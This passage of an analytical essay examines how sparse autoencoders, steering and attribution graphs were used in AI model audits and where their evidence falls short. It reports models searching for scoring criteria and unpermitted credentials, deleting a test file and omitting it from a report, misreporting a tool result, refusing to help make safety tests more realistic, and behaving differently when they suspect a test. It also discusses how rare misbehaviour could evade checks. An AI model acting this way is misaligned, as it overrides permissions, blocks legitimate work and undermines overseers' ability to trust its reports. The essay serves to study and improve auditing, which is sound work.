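None of the three interpretability sections reports a behavioural divergence, so readers can't tell how much of the activations the SAEs captured, or how much the model's output would change if the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the activations. Each SAE also used activations from only one layer, in the middle of the network or about two-thirds of the way through, so it can't capture anything the model computes after that layer.

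The missing figures matter little for most of these uses. To monitor Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose latents for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, and flagged training transcripts in which a latent's highest value exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction about the concept, and researchers read the worst of the rest. In one, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for its scoring criteria. The search commands are in the transcript, so anyone who reads it can confirm the search without trusting the SAE.

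This method needs the filtering because a threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each latent. If false alarms were independent across 50 latents, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one.

An SAE may not be the best detector for a concept that an auditor can name in advance. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on raw activations, detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from SAE latents, most clearly on kinds of text that the classifiers were not trained on. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Classifiers with the correct labels also beat the best latents in the experiments on artificial data. A probe learns one distinction from labelled examples, while an SAE has to spread its latents over everything in the text.

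SAEs keep an advantage when auditors don't know what to look for. Anthropic ranked latents by how much more active they were in the final version of Sonnet 4.5 than in an early one. On tests of misbehaviour, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten with the largest increases. The auditors didn't have to choose that concept in advance. The finding suggested that the model increasingly recognised the tests as artificial, and the auditors then investigated this by steering.

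### Steering a latent

The claim "this latent is active, and steering it changes behaviour" depends very little on how completely the SAE accounts for the model's computation. To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the original model's residual stream. The SAE's reconstruction does not replace the model's activations, so the experiment does not introduce reconstruction error.

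In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the model faced 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. It misbehaved in none of them, and in more than 80% it said it might be in a test. Anthropic then inhibited 14 directions one at a time. Ten were latents for concepts such as fake content or living in a simulation. The other four were contrastive vectors, which are differences between the model's activations on paired prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Inhibiting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios.

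As a control, Anthropic inhibited ten random latents at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour, so the effect is unlikely to be a general result of strong disturbance. But for most of the 14 directions, inhibition produced misbehaviour in only 0–5% of scenarios, which is five responses at most, so there is little evidence about any one of them. Inhibiting the directions produced no misbehaviour in a set of scenarios about financial crime.

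The experiment tests the effect of a direction, and explaining that effect by the latent's label requires a further assumption. Suppose one coordinate of the activation represents "this is a test" and another represents caution, and a latent labelled "fake content" has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. Subtracting five times this direction changes the activation by $(-4, -3)$, which reduces both. The model may then misbehave because it is less cautious, whether or not it still represents the scenario as a test. Anthropic could not exclude this explanation, but considered it less likely because none of the latents' labels referred to ethics. The labels are only partial evidence against it, because they are based on the text that activates the latent, which depends on its encoder, and on the output tokens that its direction promotes most. Neither shows what the direction does in the layers between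 the latent and the output.

Steering also can't show how much a latent affects the model's behaviour without steering. Anthropic tested this on 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention tests, the activity of four of the latents distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. The latents probably play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

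The effect of steering a latent can reverse depending on how strongly it is steered. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had no permission to use while a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Anthropic found that weakening the latent stopped the search because the model approached the task by ordinary means instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate steering increased misbehaviour and stronger steering led to refusals.

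Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the latent support this, since all were negative, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But the similarity is slight. The highest cosines were 0.13, so each direction accounts for less than 2% of the latent's squared length. Whatever the reason, a result at a single strength could have led an auditor to conclude either that the latent promotes dangerous actions or that it prevents them.

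### Explaining one answer

The claim "this circuit produced the behaviour" is about the mechanism on one input. It requires the replacement model to reach the answer through the same steps as the original model on that prompt, but it doesn't require the latents to be closed over all text.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, a software tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents for deception were active, which raised the possibility that the model was lying. Anthropic then computed an attribution graph using crosscoders, whose latents span several layers, like those of cross-layer transcoders. One route led from the tool's output to a latent for "ends in 92". A stronger route led from a latent for "ends in 91", which had become active while the model was reading the question. The model appeared to have worked out the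 answer early and copied it later.

The timing of the deception latents supports this reading. According to the card, they were active on tokens after the model had written 491. A language model's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so activity on those later tokens can't have caused the answer. This argument holds no matter how inaccurate the crosscoders are. Anthropic concluded that the model probably did not intend to deceive when it wrote the number but recognised afterwards that its report was misleading.

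The graph is weaker evidence because the card doesn't report how much influence the error nodes have. Suppose the early calculation supplied 45% of the score for 491, a second route supplied 25%, and error nodes supplied 30%. If the error nodes' 30% belonged to the second route, that route would supply 55% and be the main cause. The card also describes no intervention on the circuit. An auditor could suppress the "ends in 91" latent where the model read the question and check whether it then reported 492.

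Independent evidence supports a second graph in the same audit. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. The graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" latent that was active while the model read the problem, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. Anthropic also knew that the answer key was wrong and that training had rewarded the model for 48. This training record is good evidence of memorisation on its own, so its agreement with the graph makes the graph more credible.

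### Arguing from silence

The most important conclusion for releasing a model is that no dangerous mechanism is present. SAEs support this conclusion least, because it requires the SAE to have latents for whatever is dangerous and those latents to be active whenever it occurs.

In one case from the Mythos Preview audit, the SAE probably lacked a latent for a relevant concept. Anthropic had told the model to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. On about 10% of the tokens, the activation verbaliser produced text about a grader, such as a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". Latents for knowingly breaking rules were also active, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the SAE was too small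 to have learned the concept. But the verbaliser might have been wrong, since the instructions mentioned a reward and it could have produced the text about a grader from that alone.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic took a similar lack of active latents as reassurance. The model had refused to help make safety tests more realistic, giving the odd reason that this would undermine them. Anthropic worried that this was a false excuse, but the only latents for concealment or false excuses it found active at that point were already active on the user's request. It attributed these to the model's view of the request. This explanation is reasonable, but a model being deceptive about a request involving deception could show the same pattern.

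How much silence is worth depends on how often the latents catch the real thing. Suppose that before looking, an auditor puts the chance of a false excuse at 10%, and that the latents raise a false alarm in 5% of honest cases:

| False excuses that activate the latents | Chance of a false excuse after silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 0% | 10.5% |

If deception latents detect 90% of deception, their failure to activate is strong evidence against it, but at a detection rate of 30% it hardly changes the auditor's opinion. None of the three system cards gives this rate for its deception latents. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic reports that it found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training, but acknowledges that these experiments were "far from airtight".

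The usual SAE scores can't supply the missing rate. Take a feature that is active on one token in a million and that, when active, adds a tenth of an average token's variance. Its share of the total variance is

$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7}$$

or one part in ten million. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.2 and loses this feature completely, its FVU rises to 0.2000001. Behavioural divergence has the same weakness. If losing the feature changed the output by a KL divergence of 5 on every token where it mattered, which is a very large change, the average would rise by only 0.000005. A test on a million tokens would have a 37% chance of containing no example at all.

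Behavioural tests can also miss rare failures. As with interventions, a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs at rate $p$ takes about $3/p$ independent tests. Zero failures in 10,000 tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day would fail 3,000 times daily. Anthropic reran 9,000 past coding requests with Opus 4.6 and flagged no sabotage, which puts the upper bound at about 3.3 in 10,000. If the check catches only half of all sabotage, the upper bound doubles to 6.7 in 10,000.

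The limit also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand transcripts that are close variants of 100 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would raise the limit on the failure rate to 3%. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them. Anthropic reports that NLAs showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

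A model could also try to misbehave too rarely to show up in tests. The Mythos Preview audit has some evidence against this. Anthropic told three Claude models to take a harmless action 1% of the time and sampled each 4,000 times. A model that followed the instruction would have acted about 40 times. None of the three took the action unless the prompt contained a random string or suggested a way to generate one. These models are evidently bad at acting at random, but a model could also misbehave in response to a rare cue, which this test does not cover.

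Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a claim of this third kind, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, Anthropic relied on the same report to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from that model's misalignment as low. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. If either is true, a clean assessment is weaker evidence, because a model that can hide its behaviour or recognise a test is more likely to pass.

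### SAEs from another version of the model

Developers keep changing a model up to the last weeks before release, and training a new SAE for every version takes a lot of compute. For each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained one SAE on a version from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic then applied that SAE to other versions of the model after checking that reconstruction error and sparsity "remained stable".

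An SAE's average FVU can stay almost the same when later training adds a rare feature to the model. Suppose the new feature is active on one token in 10,000 and adds as much variance there as an average token has. The old SAE has no latent for it, but its FVU rises only from 0.2000 to 0.2001. An auditor would call that stable and miss the kind of feature that audits of post-training are meant to find. This further weakens the finding that no deception latents grew in Sonnet 4.5, because the comparison could reveal changes only along directions that the old SAE had already learned.

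An SAE's scores can stay exactly the same while the effects of its latents change greatly. Suppose an SAE reads layer 20 and later training changes only the layers after it. The same input still produces the same activations at layer 20, so the code and the reconstruction error don't change either. But if training reverses the sign of a weight in a later layer, a latent that used to promote refusal may now promote compliance. In terms of closure, the encoder still fits, but the rule that maps its code to the next layer's code has changed.

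Anthropic found that the effects of steering individual latents in Mythos Preview often changed over post-training, which made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in the latents' activity. In Sonnet 4.5, inhibiting the same directions caused more misbehaviour in an earlier version than in the final one. A steering result from one version of a model therefore may not hold for another. Anthropic did not trace these changes in effect to particular layers. It ran most of its interpretability work on early versions of Mythos Preview and warned that the behaviours might not fully represent those of the final version.

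The same caution applies when an auditor uses the original model's SAE on a pruned model. If pruning affects only later layers, the SAE's scores will not reflect the change. If pruning affects earlier layers, it can turn off a latent without removing the feature. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and receives an input of 1.1 whenever a certain concept is present. Pruning that lowers this input to 0.9 turns the latent off, although the pruned model may still use the concept. Equal accuracy does not rule this out, since Asiaee's pruned networks recovered nearly all their accuracy whichever neurons they had lost. The auditor would have to recheck the thresholds on labelled examples and repeat the steering experiments on the pruned model.

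### Choosing which cases to review

Auditors can't read every transcript, but they could use an SAE to decide which to read first. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a version of this idea on two open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear classifier on each model's latents to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then altered the requests, for example by adding irrelevant context, and looked for altered versions that the classifier misclassified.

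Their ranking depends on the margin, which is how far the classifier's score lies on the correct side of its threshold. For each request they found latents that changed strongly, and in a consistent direction, across five altered versions. They calculated how much these latents reduced the margin on average and subtracted that from the original margin. The cases with the smallest remainder come first:

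| Request | Original margin | Average reduction | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A ranking by the original margin would put B first, but A is closer to failing once someone alters it.

Mei and Ma counted a case as a failure if the classifier was wrong on at least two of ten further versions. They scored each ranking by the probability that a random failing case ranks ahead of a random non-failing case. The original margin alone scored 0.863 on Gemma and 0.901 on Llama. The remaining margin scored 0.935 and 0.958, close to the 0.965 and 0.964 from using every latent.

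This is good evidence that a few latents can identify where a classifier built on them is fragile. Every failure was a mistake by the classifier, so the result is not evidence about the language model's own behaviour. It also does not concern dark matter, because the remainder in this method is the classifier's margin, not an SAE's reconstruction error.

Ranking tokens by reconstruction error could still help an auditor narrow the search for a missing feature, because the added error is far more visible on the feature's own token than in the average. The rare feature in the earlier calculation adds a tenth of an average token's variance. If the SAE misses it, the error on that token rises from 0.2 to 0.3 of the average variance. But ordinary errors vary too. If they are normally distributed around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2.3% of ordinary tokens have an error above 0.3.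 In a million tokens, that is about 23,000, so the auditor would need another signal to find the one with the missing feature.

### What an audit report would have to state

The three system cards leave out figures that a reader needs to judge SAE evidence. If an audit uses an SAE for anything beyond finding transcripts, its report should state which model version and layer the SAE was trained on, how many latents it has, and how many are active on average. It should give the FVU and KL divergence on the model version under audit, separately for ordinary text and for the transcripts in question. The FVU should exclude any single direction that dominates the variance. The report should also give the largest errors, since averages hide rare ones.

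The remaining requirements depend on the claim:

- For steering, the report should show the effect at every strength tried, in both directions, and compare those strengths with the latent's natural range. It should state how many latents the experimenters tried and how many random ones served as controls. Ten latents that each have a 5% chance of a false positive will produce at least one about 40% of the time.
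- For a circuit, it should give the share of influence that passes through error nodes, and the results of interventions on the original model that the auditors predicted beforehand, including predictions that failed.
- For an absence, it should state how often the same latents detect known cases, how many independent tests the auditors ran, and on what kinds of text.

The detection rate is the hardest of these to obtain, because nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to test on. As a substitute, a developer could run auditing games, planting different hidden motives in copies of the model and counting how many the auditors find with the SAE they intend to use. If the auditors found all of 30 independent cases, the true detection rate would be at least 90% with 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to motives like the planted ones, because the model might represent a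 motive that arose by itself in training differently.
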